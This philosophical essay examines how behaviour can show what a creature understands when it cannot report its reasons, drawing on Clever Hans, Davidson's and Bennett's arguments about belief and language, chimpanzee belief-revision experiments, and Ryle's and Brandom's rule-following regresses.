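# Inferring cognition from behaviour when the subject cannot report its reasons

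## What can behaviour tell us about a mind that cannot explain itself?

Psychologists, biologists and philosophers often have to judge what a creature understands from its behaviour, because it cannot tell them. Animals and infants are the usual cases, but some patients and many machines raise the same difficulty. People make such inferences every day and often get them right, but they can also go badly wrong, even with experts watching, as happened in Berlin in 1904 with a horse called Clever Hans.

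### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, who had spent four years teaching him much as one would a schoolchild, using wooden pins, a counting frame, a chart of letters, and rewards of bread and carrots. Von Osten showed him daily in a courtyard and charged nothing. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) records his feats. When asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, Hans tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, spelled words by tapping the row and place of each letter on a chart, told the time from a watch, and identified the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a thirteen- or fourteen-year-old child.

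Many people suspected a trick. On 12 September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a statement that they had found none, based partly on the fact that Hans also answered other people while von Osten was away. The signers took no position on whether the horse could think, but they believed they could exclude unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many readers took the statement as confirmation that the horse was intelligent. Stumpf later pointed out that the wording left open the possibility of unintentional signs of a kind nobody yet knew.

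Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker of Stumpf's, ran the experiments that autumn. In his first control, the questioner did not know the answer to the question he put to Hans. Pfungst mixed these trials with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse or a bad day. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. In a second control, large blinders kept Hans from seeing the questioner.

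| Test | Correct with the cue available | Correct with the cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals (questioner knows / does not know) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word (knows / does not know) | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers (knows / does not know) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a requested number (questioner in view / out of view) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

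The blinders had to be big enough to block Hans's view of the questioner. With an earlier, smaller pair, the experimenters could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether he had peeped round the edge, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see. By that count, Hans was right more than half the time without seeing the questioner, and the visual explanation would have seemed wrong.

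The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads jerked very slightly upward, and Hans stopped. A questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get the right answer, so Hans did not need to read faces, although popular accounts often say he did, as does the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Pfungst confirmed the cue by giving it on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, did not move until 14, and got 14.

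The questioner's movements also explained the details of Hans's behaviour that had looked most like thought. Von Osten leaned further forward when the answer was a large number, and Hans tapped faster the further his questioner leaned. To spectators, it had looked as if Hans was hurrying to finish a dull task. His answer was out by one when the questioner moved his head a moment too early or too late.

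The controls refuted the fairly specific claim that Hans could count, calculate, read and do the rest of his repertoire. They also showed that he could pick up movements that an experienced circus manager had missed, hold his attention on them, and link them to a small set of actions that earned food. Stumpf and Pfungst, who obtained the result, disagreed about what else it showed. Stumpf thought it supported the old philosophical view that animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals, lack conceptual thought. Pfungst, more cautiously, noted that a stalled and isolated domestic horse is hardly a normal specimen, and that nothing in the experiments justified a return to Descartes's picture of the animal as a machine. His caution seems right, because four years of school arithmetic test only one way of teaching a horse, and failure at it is weak evidence about what horses can do with problems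 of their own.

### The vocabulary of the problem

Nobody needed to deny that Hans had *cognition*, meaning processes such as learning, memory, inference and decision that produce flexible behaviour. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, prefer a wider definition, on which cognition is whatever lets an animal take in, process, store and act on information. They worry that flexible behaviour is awkward to use as evidence of cognition if it is already part of the definition. On either definition, the dispute over Hans was about which kind of cognition he had.

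The kind he had was *associative learning*, which links stimuli, responses and outcomes that have occurred together, such as the head going up, the foot going back and a carrot arriving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes how researchers commonly treat association as the default explanation, which any richer one has to improve on. They often appeal to Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not credit behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one can explain it.

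Before the controls, everything the spectators had seen Hans do fitted calculation and cue-following equally well. This is *underdetermination*, where the same evidence fits two or more rival explanations. Mikhalevich and colleagues regard it as pervasive in research on animal minds, though they mean underdetermination by the evidence available so far, which further evidence may resolve, as it did for Hans within a few weeks.

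While the evidence is still open, observers can make two opposite mistakes. *Over-attribution* is crediting a subject with a capacity it lacks. People do this readily. In a 1944 study recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers made up a story about what the shapes intended. *Under-attribution* is denying a subject a capacity it has. This can happen when a subject's *performance*, what it shows on a given test, falls short of its *competence*, the capacity it has. In the best-known test of self-recognition, an experimenter marks an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal uses a mirror to investigate the mark. Gorillas often fail, but they also tend to avoid eye contact, which they treat as a threat, so a gorilla may fail because it avoids looking at its reflection. Dogs fail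 too, yet in a version that uses scent they spend less time sniffing their own urine than that of other dogs. Performance can also exceed competence, as Hans's did in arithmetic.

### Why wants and beliefs come as a pair

Von Osten did not accept the findings. Hans's friends already had an explanation for his failures with questioners who did not know the answer. They said the sensitive animal noticed their ignorance, lost respect for them and amused himself at their expense. When Hans kept giving five as the answer to two times two, von Osten called it stubbornness.

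Excuses of this kind keep the belief (Hans knows the answer) and change the desire (Hans does not care to give it). The philosopher Jonathan Bennett explained why such an excuse is always available. We can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we already know what it thinks, and vice versa. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett, 1990) gives the example of an animal that climbs a tree. It may have wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, wanted food and thought the treetop was edible, or wanted a mate and thought one was waiting. Anyone can invent endless belief-desire pairs like these for a single act, but because nothing connects the pair for one act to the pair for the next, they don't predict what the animal will do.

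We therefore cannot settle an animal's beliefs first and then its desires. A single theory has to supply both, and Bennett proposes two constraints on it. The first is that what an animal believes should depend in some regular way on what it can currently see, hear or smell. The second is that its desires should stay fairly steady. They may change slowly, or quickly when something observable explains the change, as when a hungry animal has just gorged itself. If an animal's basic desires shifted rapidly and without any outward sign, nobody could predict or explain its behaviour. Bennett grants that even with these constraints, two slightly different accounts of an animal's mind might fit equally well, with no fact to decide between them.

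The excuses for Hans meet these constraints poorly. Because Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, the horse's wish to cooperate would have had to switch on and off between questions, depending on what the questioner knew. A determined defender could claim that it did, since the excuse includes a trigger. But the excuse doesn't explain why a horse who knew the number 13, facing a man who also knew it, would tap exactly 20 when the man stayed bent until 20. If Hans simply wanted food and was good at noticing head movements, we would expect that result and all the others.

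The same approach shows when an explanation should include a belief. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, imagines an animal that gives a certain cry whenever a dark patch appears in the middle of a clear sky. That could be a fixed response to a visual stimulus. If the animal also gave the cry in response to dozens of other stimuli that shared no colour, shape, sound or smell, but were all evidence of a nearby predator, a long list of separate reflexes could still explain its behaviour. But it would be much simpler to say that the animal thinks a predator is nearby and wants its companions safe, and Bennett argues that this single explanation justifies attributing a belief. The same reasoning counts against crediting Hans with an understanding of arithmetic or language, because small movements of the questioner's head could explain his correct answers about fractions, dates,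 spelling and music.

### How much one result should count

What should break the tie when two explanations both fit? Mikhalevich and colleagues argue that only more evidence can do it, including evidence from outside the experiment, such as what is known of a species' ecology, nervous system and evolutionary relatives. Probability theory gives this a simple form. Let A be the hypothesis that the horse does arithmetic, C the hypothesis that it follows a cue, and E the result of a test. Then

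$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid C)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how plausible A was relative to C before the test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if A is true, divided by its probability if C is true. A result that both hypotheses predict equally well has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, even if the behaviour is impressive.

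The following numbers are invented. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 9 that Hans does arithmetic rather than follows cues. Hans then passes an ordinary test, which he would do with probability 0.9 if he could calculate and 0.6 if he followed cues. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6. Suppose instead that he passes with a questioner who does not know the answer. This test is harder, so suppose a calculating horse would pass with probability 0.8, and a cue-following horse, which could pass only by luck, with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is now 16, and the same starting odds become 16 to 9, so the observer should think arithmetic more likely than not.

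A test that a cue-follower would probably fail is informative whether the horse passes or fails. On the same invented figures, a single failure with a questioner who doesn't know the answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, which lowers the odds from 1:9 to about 1:43. The real Hans failed that kind of test dozens of times.

Ordinary passes are not independent of one another. If they were, seven would slightly outweigh one pass with a questioner who did not know the answer. But a horse that has found a reliable cue on Monday will very likely find it again on Tuesday. After a few successes, the next is almost as likely if the horse is using a cue as if it is doing arithmetic, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Thousands of spectators over many months had therefore learned much less than their number suggests.

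The formula is also limited because a likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses somebody has thought of. When the September statement rejected deliberate trickery, readers whose only other hypothesis was a thinking horse took it as proved that the horse could think. Stumpf did consider an unintentional signal, but he expected a faint nasal whisper because he could not believe that a horse would see a movement that a circus manager had missed.

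### What a report would add

A *report* here is a subject's own statement, in words or an agreed signal, of what it thinks or why it acted. Reports are ordinarily useful because they can distinguish between explanations that make an act equally likely but predict very different answers to the question "why did you do that?"

Pfungst happened to produce a neat demonstration. He moved the work to the laboratory and played the horse himself: twenty-five people in turn thought of a number or a simple sum, and he tapped with his hand until he saw a signal to stop. All but two of them made the same involuntary movements that had guided Hans. On one occasion he stopped at three because he saw the questioner's head jerk. The questioner had been thinking of four, and wrote down, without having seen the tapper's entry, that the tension had become so extreme that it was impossible to get beyond three.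 On another occasion Pfungst again stopped at three. This time the questioner had wanted two, and noted having let go of the number too late. From outside, the two events are the same: a small movement of the head at the third tap. The notes reveal that one was a premature release and the other a delayed one, and only the questioner could say which number had been the target in the first place. (The same people had no idea that they were moving their heads, so a report can also be silent or mistaken about a cause.)

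Hans nodded or shook his head as if to report whether he had understood a question, but he was responding to movements of the questioner's head, as he was in everything else he did. An agreed signal therefore counts as a report only once we have some reason to think the subject uses it as one. Bennett leaves language out of his account for a similar reason. He argues that we can recognise sounds as language, and know that a speaker means something by them, only if we can find out some of what the speaker thinks and wants in other ways. If he is right, reports can add to what we infer from behaviour but cannot wholly replace it.

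Several kinds of subject give no report of their reasons. Nonhuman animals are the largest group. Infants who do not yet speak are another, and Bennett includes very young humans among his "animals". Some patients can neither speak nor make a deliberate signal. Many machines return only an answer, a label or a move in a game. Mitchell groups babies, animals and AI systems together as "alien intelligences", and urges people who test AI to borrow the control experiments that psychologists devised for babies and animals. Language models fit the group less neatly because they will write out reasons when asked, and sometimes unprompted, but those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

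## Must a creature be able to state its reasons in order to have them?

Anyone who treats a missing report as a gap in the evidence assumes that the creature has reasons, and that we lack only the easiest way to learn them. Many philosophers reject that assumption. Lingualists hold that thought depends on language, so a creature without language has no beliefs and nothing that could be its reason for acting. Descartes held a version of this view. The best-known modern argument for it comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, although his readers disagree about whether he meant to defend the full claim.

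### Davidson's argument

Davidson spread the argument over several papers, mainly "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). Put together, it goes like this:

1. To have any one belief, a creature must have many related beliefs.
2. To have beliefs at all, it must have the concept of belief, which means grasping that what it takes to be so may not be so. A capacity for surprise shows that it has this concept.
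3. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have the concept of belief.
4. So only a creature that interprets speech has beliefs.
5. To act for a reason is to act because of something one wants and something one believes.
6. So only a creature that interprets speech acts for reasons.

Step 4 follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 shows how much even a simple belief involves. Davidson borrows an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog misses the swerve, runs on to the oak and paws at the trunk. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But somebody with a belief about an oak, or any other tree, also has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they have leaves and roots and don't fly. No particular one of these is required, but without many of them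 the belief wouldn't be about trees.

Davidson's claim that a belief requires a network of related beliefs seems right, but it doesn't exclude dogs. A dog may take trees to be things that stay put, that cats can climb and that dogs can't. This is still a network, though it is smaller than ours, so "tree" may translate the dog's thought badly. Davidson adds that beliefs have definite content, like that of sentences. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that this supports lingualism only if nothing except language can have definite content, which Davidson never shows. It is also doubtful that all human beliefs are so definite.

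The premise about the concept of belief is harder to assess, because the phrase can mean more or less. Roskies first tries a demanding reading, on which a creature must understand that others can hold false beliefs. Children traditionally pass tests of this at about four. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone would claim that they believe nothing. (Some psychologists think that infants already understand false belief. If they do, the concept doesn't need language, and premise 3 is false instead.)

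Davidson's remarks about surprise suggest that he wanted something weaker. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find none, I notice a contrast between what I believed and what is true. Roskies replies that infants and monkeys look longer at events that violate their expectations, so surprise doesn't require language. I don't think this quite settles the question. Longer looking shows that an infant has registered a mismatch, which even a simple alarm can do, but by surprise Davidson meant realising that one had been wrong.

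Other experiments come closer to testing for what Davidson meant by surprise. *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023) describes a 2016 study by Krachun and colleagues in which chimpanzees chose between a large grape that looked small through one lens and a small grape that looked large through another. Every chimpanzee passed by choosing the large grape. They are unlikely to have learned a rule such as "take the smaller-looking one", because chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such rules. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees chose between two cups and could then exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They accepted the exchange more often when they had not been able to see where the food went. A sceptic can say that they had a low expectation of food and no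 thought about their own belief. The sceptic must then say what a speechless animal could do that would count as surprise in Davidson's sense, because surprise is not a test if no behaviour could count.

Premise 3 rests on what Davidson called *triangulation*. A child and a teacher both react to a rabbit, and each also reacts to the other's reaction. Davidson argued that this interaction fixes what the child's response is about. Without it, we would have no grounds for saying that the response was about the rabbit rather than, for instance, the pattern of light in the child's eye. The interaction also lets the child compare its own view with someone else's, and so form the idea of how things are regardless of who is looking. Roskies objects that two creatures could triangulate without speech, by acting together. Roskies also argues that the child must already treat the teacher as part of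 the outside world before it can triangulate, so triangulation can't be where the idea of an outside world comes from. To complete his argument, Davidson needed to show that a creature could get the contrast between belief and truth only through communication, but he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

### Having no reasons and having unknown ones

Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues that Davidson did not claim that speechless creatures lack beliefs, only that we can never confirm that they have them. Suppose Fido's owner is both the President of the United States and the tallest man in the neighbourhood, and Fido wags his tail when his owner comes home. Fido might believe that his owner is home, that the President is home, or that the tallest man in the neighbourhood is home. A person could accept one of these sentences and reject another, but nothing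 Fido does will show which of them he believes.

Some of Davidson's words support Couto. Discussing monkeys that cry out at danger, he says that we need not credit them with beliefs to explain the cry, and adds that he is not arguing that they have none. But elsewhere he says outright that a creature must interpret speech in order to think. His general theory also makes it hard to separate the milder reading from the stronger one. Davidson was an *interpretationist*, meaning he thought that the best interpretation of a creature's behaviour fixes what it believes. On that theory, if no interpretation of Fido is better than its rivals, there is no further fact about what Fido believes. Someone who thinks beliefs are states inside the animal that exist whether or not anybody can identify them has no reason to conclude that there is no such fact just because we can't tell what Fido believes.

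Couto also raises a difficulty for the milder claim. Speech narrows the range of interpretations but, as Davidson insisted, never reduces it to one. If we couldn't know whether a dog thinks because several interpretations remain open, we couldn't know whether our neighbours think either. Couto answers that language brings in standards of correctness, which let us judge a creature rational despite some remaining indeterminacy. That may be right, but then the argument no longer depends on our inability to choose between descriptions of the dog's belief.

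Researchers often don't need to know exactly how an animal thinks of an object to identify its reason for acting. An experimenter may have good evidence that a chimpanzee reaches for the left-hand box because it believes the food is there, without knowing whether it thinks of the contents as apple, as food or in some way that English has no word for.

### Bennett's honey-bees

Jonathan Bennett started on this problem in 1963, when he noticed that he was treating the ability to judge that something is so as the ability to say it. In his preface to the second edition of *Rationality*, Bennett (1986) recalls being unable to explain why an amoeba's movement north, away from a drop of acid, doesn't count as a statement about where the acid is, or at least as evidence that the amoeba has a belief about this.

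Bennett's book in reply, *Rationality* (1964), begins with honey-bees. A bee that has found food dances in the hive, the dance varies with the direction and distance of the food, and other bees fly to the place. Bennett argues that bees are not rational, even though the dance somewhat resembles a language. He imagines bees with richer and richer dances, and concludes that to be rational they would need to make both statements about the past and general statements. The real dance concerns only the food at one place now. To give reasons for its dance, a bee would have to convey more than that, for instance that there was clover in the field yesterday and that clover lasts for weeks. Bennett also argues that neither kind of judgement is possible without the other.

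Bennett concluded that animals without language cannot have beliefs of either kind, because they could never show them. A dog that digs where it buried a bone may remember burying it, but the belief that there is a bone here now explains the digging equally well. Melis and Monsó mention a more recent case, in which scrub-jays adjust how they hide food according to whether another bird could see them hiding it. The jay may have a belief about what happened, but the belief that "this hiding place isn't safe" might be enough to explain its behaviour. Bennett's challenge is therefore harder to meet than it looks. His inference from "cannot show" to "cannot have" is weaker, and resembles Davidson's slide from what we can establish about a creature to what is true of it.

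Bennett twice changed his mind about his arguments linking past beliefs, general beliefs and language. He criticised and retracted them in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), then in 1986 called the retraction too hasty, though he gave up a use he had made of them in interpreting Kant. He never held that all belief needs language. When he denied that bees have rationality, he was using the word, as he had stipulated, for whatever mental difference in kind separates humans from other animals. He was not denying that an animal without language can have a reason for what it does.

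### Responding, acting and reflecting

Much of the dispute comes from running together three abilities.

*Responding to facts that are reasons* requires very little. An amoeba does it when it moves away from acid, because the acid is a good reason to leave. Starlings do it when they walk to food that is very close and fly to food that is further off, which gives them the most energy for the effort. Melis and Monsó note that standards like this are so easy to meet that plants, thermostats and even a digestive system would pass.

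*Acting for a reason* also requires that the consideration move the agent through how things seem to it and what it wants. Melis and Monsó imagine a thirsty gazelle at a waterhole. It looks around, takes the place to be safe and starts to drink. Then it hears a rustle in the bushes and runs. To explain why it ran at that moment, we have to mention what it heard and what it took the sound to mean.

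*Reflecting on reasons as reasons* means considering whether the rustle is good evidence of a predator, given that the wind is blowing.

Glock (2019), in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals*, argues that higher animals can act for reasons even if they cannot reflect on them. He takes reasons to be objective conditions rather than states of mind. If that is right, a gazelle's reason for running is the danger in the bushes, and it can act on that without thinking about its own beliefs. Susan Hurley, in "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003) and later work, also credits animals with reasons, but only ones tied to particular contexts. A monkey might infer who outranks whom from a chain of encounters but be unable to make the same inference about food. Hurley described such animals as occupying "islands of practical rationality". Her view counters a common argument for lingualism,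 that real reasons must be usable on any subject, as sentences are.

Stephen Butterfill's "Two Kinds of Purposive Action" (2001) distinguishes action directed at a goal from action that the agent's own intentions and beliefs explain, so evidence that an animal is pursuing a goal is not yet evidence that it has a reason in Glock's sense. Peter Carruthers attributes belief widely and allows that even some invertebrates have concepts, but he doubts that animals think about their own thinking. He argues that curiosity involves a basic questioning attitude directed at the world, so an animal can wonder where the food is without wondering what it believes.

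In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) showed apes one view of some food and then a conflicting view that was about equally strong. The apes tended to look again before making a final choice, and checked first in the place that their earlier belief favoured. The experimenters concluded that the apes were examining the reasons for their belief. Melis and Monsó are more cautious. They see a step towards reflection, but think an ape could do this without thinking about the evidence itself.

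### The reply from those who tie reasons to language

John McDowell (*Mind and World*, 1994) can accept nearly everything in the gazelle story, including that danger is a reason to flee and that the gazelle flees from danger. But on his view, the gazelle can't respond to the danger *as* a reason, because it can't step back from its urge to run and ask whether it ought to. People gain this ability by growing up with a language and a shared practice of justification, along with the sense of correct and incorrect that Peter Winch thought essential to following any rule.

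McDowell's claim concerns what people are able to do, so the fact that they often act without reflecting does not refute it. Matthew Boyle argues further that the capacity to reflect changes the whole mind, including perception and desire, rather than adding a layer to a mind that is otherwise like a gazelle's. When a hiker runs from a rustle, we can ask her to justify running, and she can come to think that she was silly to run. Her running was open to her own criticism from the start. If Boyle is right, "acting for a reason" means something different for her than for the gazelle, and Glock has found only a verbal similarity.

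I think this shows that human reasons differ from a gazelle's in an important way. It doesn't show that the gazelle has none, because a rustle can count in favour of running, and the gazelle can run because of it, whether or not it could ever criticise itself for doing so. McDowell also needs an argument that reflection requires language. Melis and Monsó say that reflection involves identifying evidence as evidence and assessing how good it is. People usually show that they can do this by answering "why do you believe that?", but there may be other ways to show it.

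Melis and Monsó use a distinction from the theory of knowledge. An *overriding defeater* is evidence that a belief is false, as when I think my phone is on the table, then look and see that the table is bare. An *undermining defeater* removes the support for a belief without showing that it is false, as when I learn that the person who told me where the phone was is a habitual liar. The gazelle can handle the first kind by attending to the bushes. They argue that a creature has to think about whether its evidence still supports its belief to handle the second kind, and that it could do this without words.

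### Chimpanzees that change their minds

In 2023, Melis and Monsó knew of no published study designed to test animals in this way. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues published one in *Science* in 2025, titled *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*. They ran five experiments involving food hidden in boxes, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees, at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda.

In the simplest experiment, a chimpanzee got evidence that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box, then got evidence for the other box and chose again. The strong evidence was seeing the food through a glass pane, and the weak evidence was hearing a rattle when the experimenter shook the box. In a follow-up, the rattle was the strong evidence and a trail of food leading to the box was the weak evidence. The chimpanzees therefore had to treat the rattle as weaker evidence than seeing the food but stronger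 evidence than the trail.

The chimpanzees changed their choice far more often when the weaker evidence came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk, reports χ² values for 15 animals of 14.03 in the first experiment and 20.52 in the follow-up. If the order made no difference, each experiment would produce a result at least this strong less than once in a thousand times. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025), the chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other one across the five experiments.

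What rule were they following? The data files for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* list the candidates that the team fitted to the choices. Their predictions for the second choice are roughly these:

| What guides the second choice | Strong evidence, then weak | Weak evidence, then strong |
|---|---|---|
| Both pieces, added together | Stay | Switch |
| Only the stronger piece | Stay | Switch |
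| Only the first piece | Stay | Stay |
| Only the latest piece | Switch | Switch |
| Neither piece | No pattern | No pattern |

The results count against stubbornness and simply following the latest clue. They don't clearly distinguish an animal that weighs both clues from one that follows the more striking clue, since both should keep or change their choice in the same cases. The co-author Jan Engelmann said in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* that one can revise a belief without really thinking about the evidence.

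The team therefore tried three boxes, with strong evidence for one, weak evidence for another and none for the last. They removed the box with the strong evidence before the chimpanzee could choose. My Modern Met's *Research Shows Chimps Can Revise Their Choices Based on Evidence* reports that the animals picked the box with weak evidence about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So the stronger evidence had not made them disregard the weaker evidence.

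Another experiment tested how chimpanzees treat redundant evidence. They heard evidence for one box, saw evidence for the other and chose. Then the experimenter repeated the sound. In one condition the sound was a rattle, so repeating it added no information. In the other it was food dropping into the box, so a second drop meant another piece. The chimpanzees switched to the box they had heard more often after a second drop than after a second rattle. An animal that followed only the most striking clue should have switched equally often in both conditions. But the chimpanzees may have switched because two drops suggested more food, without being any surer that the box held some.

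The experiment closest to Melis and Monsó's proposal used undermining evidence. In the sound version, a trail of food led to one box and the other rattled. After the chimpanzee chose the rattling box, the experimenter took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001). The effect was about the same for sound and sight. The team also ran trials with the stone or the picture alone, to check whether the chimpanzees simply disliked boxes that had one.

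The researchers also checked for a Clever Hans problem. Coders judged from images which box was nearer to the chimpanzee at each choice, in case the experimenters had been pushing the correct box forward without noticing.

### Reflection or sensitivity to evidence?

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence "within a reflective process". In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann says it is very hard to explain the behaviour without some notion of reflection. Cathal O'Madagain, who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that the experiment with undermining evidence shows a kind of rationality that the simplest experiments do not, because the animals had to keep track of the original clue and connect the new one to it.

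They did have to connect the two, but it is less clear that they had to think about evidence. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a box is as likely to hold food as not, and rattles with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. After a rattle, the odds of food are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}=9$$

or 9 to 1. Now a stone comes out. A box with a stone in it would have rattled with probability 0.9 whether or not it also held food, so the odds become

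$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.9}{0.9}=1$$

The stone is an undermining defeater. It could explain the rattle, so the rattle no longer counts as evidence of food, but the stone doesn't show that the box is empty. The trail of food leading to the other box can then determine the choice. A leaf wouldn't have rattled, so it leaves the odds at 9 to 1.

The quantities in this calculation all concern boxes, food, stones and noises, not beliefs or evidence. A chimpanzee that knows what makes a box rattle could switch because it now thinks a stone made the noise, which is a thought about the world, like the gazelle's thought about the bushes. Christopher Krupenye, another outside researcher, is impressed by the results but agnostic about what the chimpanzees' reflection consists of, and suggests that they may think mostly in pictures. I think the study gives strong evidence that chimpanzees act for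 reasons and combine them well, but weaker evidence that they consider those reasons as reasons.

The conference abstract describes another experiment relevant to Davidson's claim about speech. A chimpanzee chose a box, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzee could tell whether the competitor had evidence, even when it couldn't see what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they themselves had it. This looks like weighing one's own view against another's without speech, although the result was much less decisive than the others (p = .043).

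Melis and Monsó suggest a stricter test of reflection. An animal that has judged a source unreliable should distrust it the first time it offers a new kind of clue, whereas one that has merely become discouraged will stop following it gradually. Cheney and Seyfarth (1988) came close to this in a study of vervet monkeys. They repeatedly played one monkey's call signalling a rival group when no such group was there. Listeners came to pay less attention to that call, and then also to a different call from the same monkey with a similar meaning, though they did not ignore it outright.

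In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues ran a test of this kind with two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. One person always indicated the correct location of a reward, and another did so only half the time. Both then indicated a location with a new action. According to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, neither the children nor the animals distinguished between the two people. Two-year-olds can talk a little, and some can say what they think, so failing this test can hardly show that a creature has no beliefs or reasons.

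## Does explaining a rule require already knowing how to follow it correctly?

If a creature can act for a reason that it cannot put into words, then putting reasons into words is a further ability. Ludwig Wittgenstein, Gilbert Ryle and Robert Brandom all give grounds for thinking that *reflective expression* (stating the reason or rule on which one acts) presupposes *normative understanding* (a grasp that there are correct and incorrect ways of doing something). On this view, people must already get some things right without a stated rule before they can state a rule or use one that somebody else has stated. This goes against the natural assumption that an explanation proves understanding and that skilled behaviour is only weak evidence of it.

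### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, rejected the assumption of many earlier philosophers that an act is intelligent only when the agent first thinks of a suitable rule or truth and then applies it. He argued that people can also think of rules well or badly. A cook may recall a maxim about pastry while the sauce is burning. Choosing the right maxim takes intelligence too, so if the assumption were true, the cook would first have to think of a rule for choosing maxims, and before that a rule for choosing those rules, and could never start cooking. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point about instruction manuals. To follow one, a person has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If every skill needed a manual, there would have to be manuals for using manuals, without end.

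Ryle adapts a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's to show that more information doesn't help someone who can't draw an inference. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells the pupil that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as another premise but still can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can go on adding truths of this kind forever with the same result. The pupil lacks the ability to move from the premises to the conclusion, which Ryle says is what knowing a rule of inference consists in.

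Some philosophers think that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge, and they have found a way to stop Ryle's regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Carl Ginet's example of a person who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing. The person uses the knowledge that this opens the door without first thinking about it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson add that only intentional acts draw on know-how, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses a skill but a clumsy person who trips does not. If a driver can notice that a light is red without intending to, then noticing it requires no further know-how, and the regress ends there.

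Whether this saves their theory is still disputed. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that automatic mechanisms can't end the regress in a way that accounts for skilled action. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, asks what the hidden knowledge explains if a mechanism applies it without intelligence. But Ginet already concedes that the person at the door gets it right without consulting a rule, which is the point that matters here.

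### Brandom's regress

Ryle's regress concerns how an intelligent act gets started. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom draws a different regress from Wittgenstein's work, about what makes an act correct. Brandom uses the term *regulism* for the view that an act is correct only because it agrees with some explicit rule. But people can also apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a museum visitor doesn't know how to read the arrows on the walls, and the staff put up a key explaining that one walks towards the point. The visitor has to read the key correctly as well. If only another key could make one reading of it correct, the visitor would have to read that key correctly too, and so on.

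Automatic mechanisms don't help with this regress. A mechanism could explain why a visitor turns left at an arrow, but not why turning left is correct, since people can also turn the wrong way automatically. Brandom concludes that some performances must be correct or incorrect in practice before anybody states the standard.

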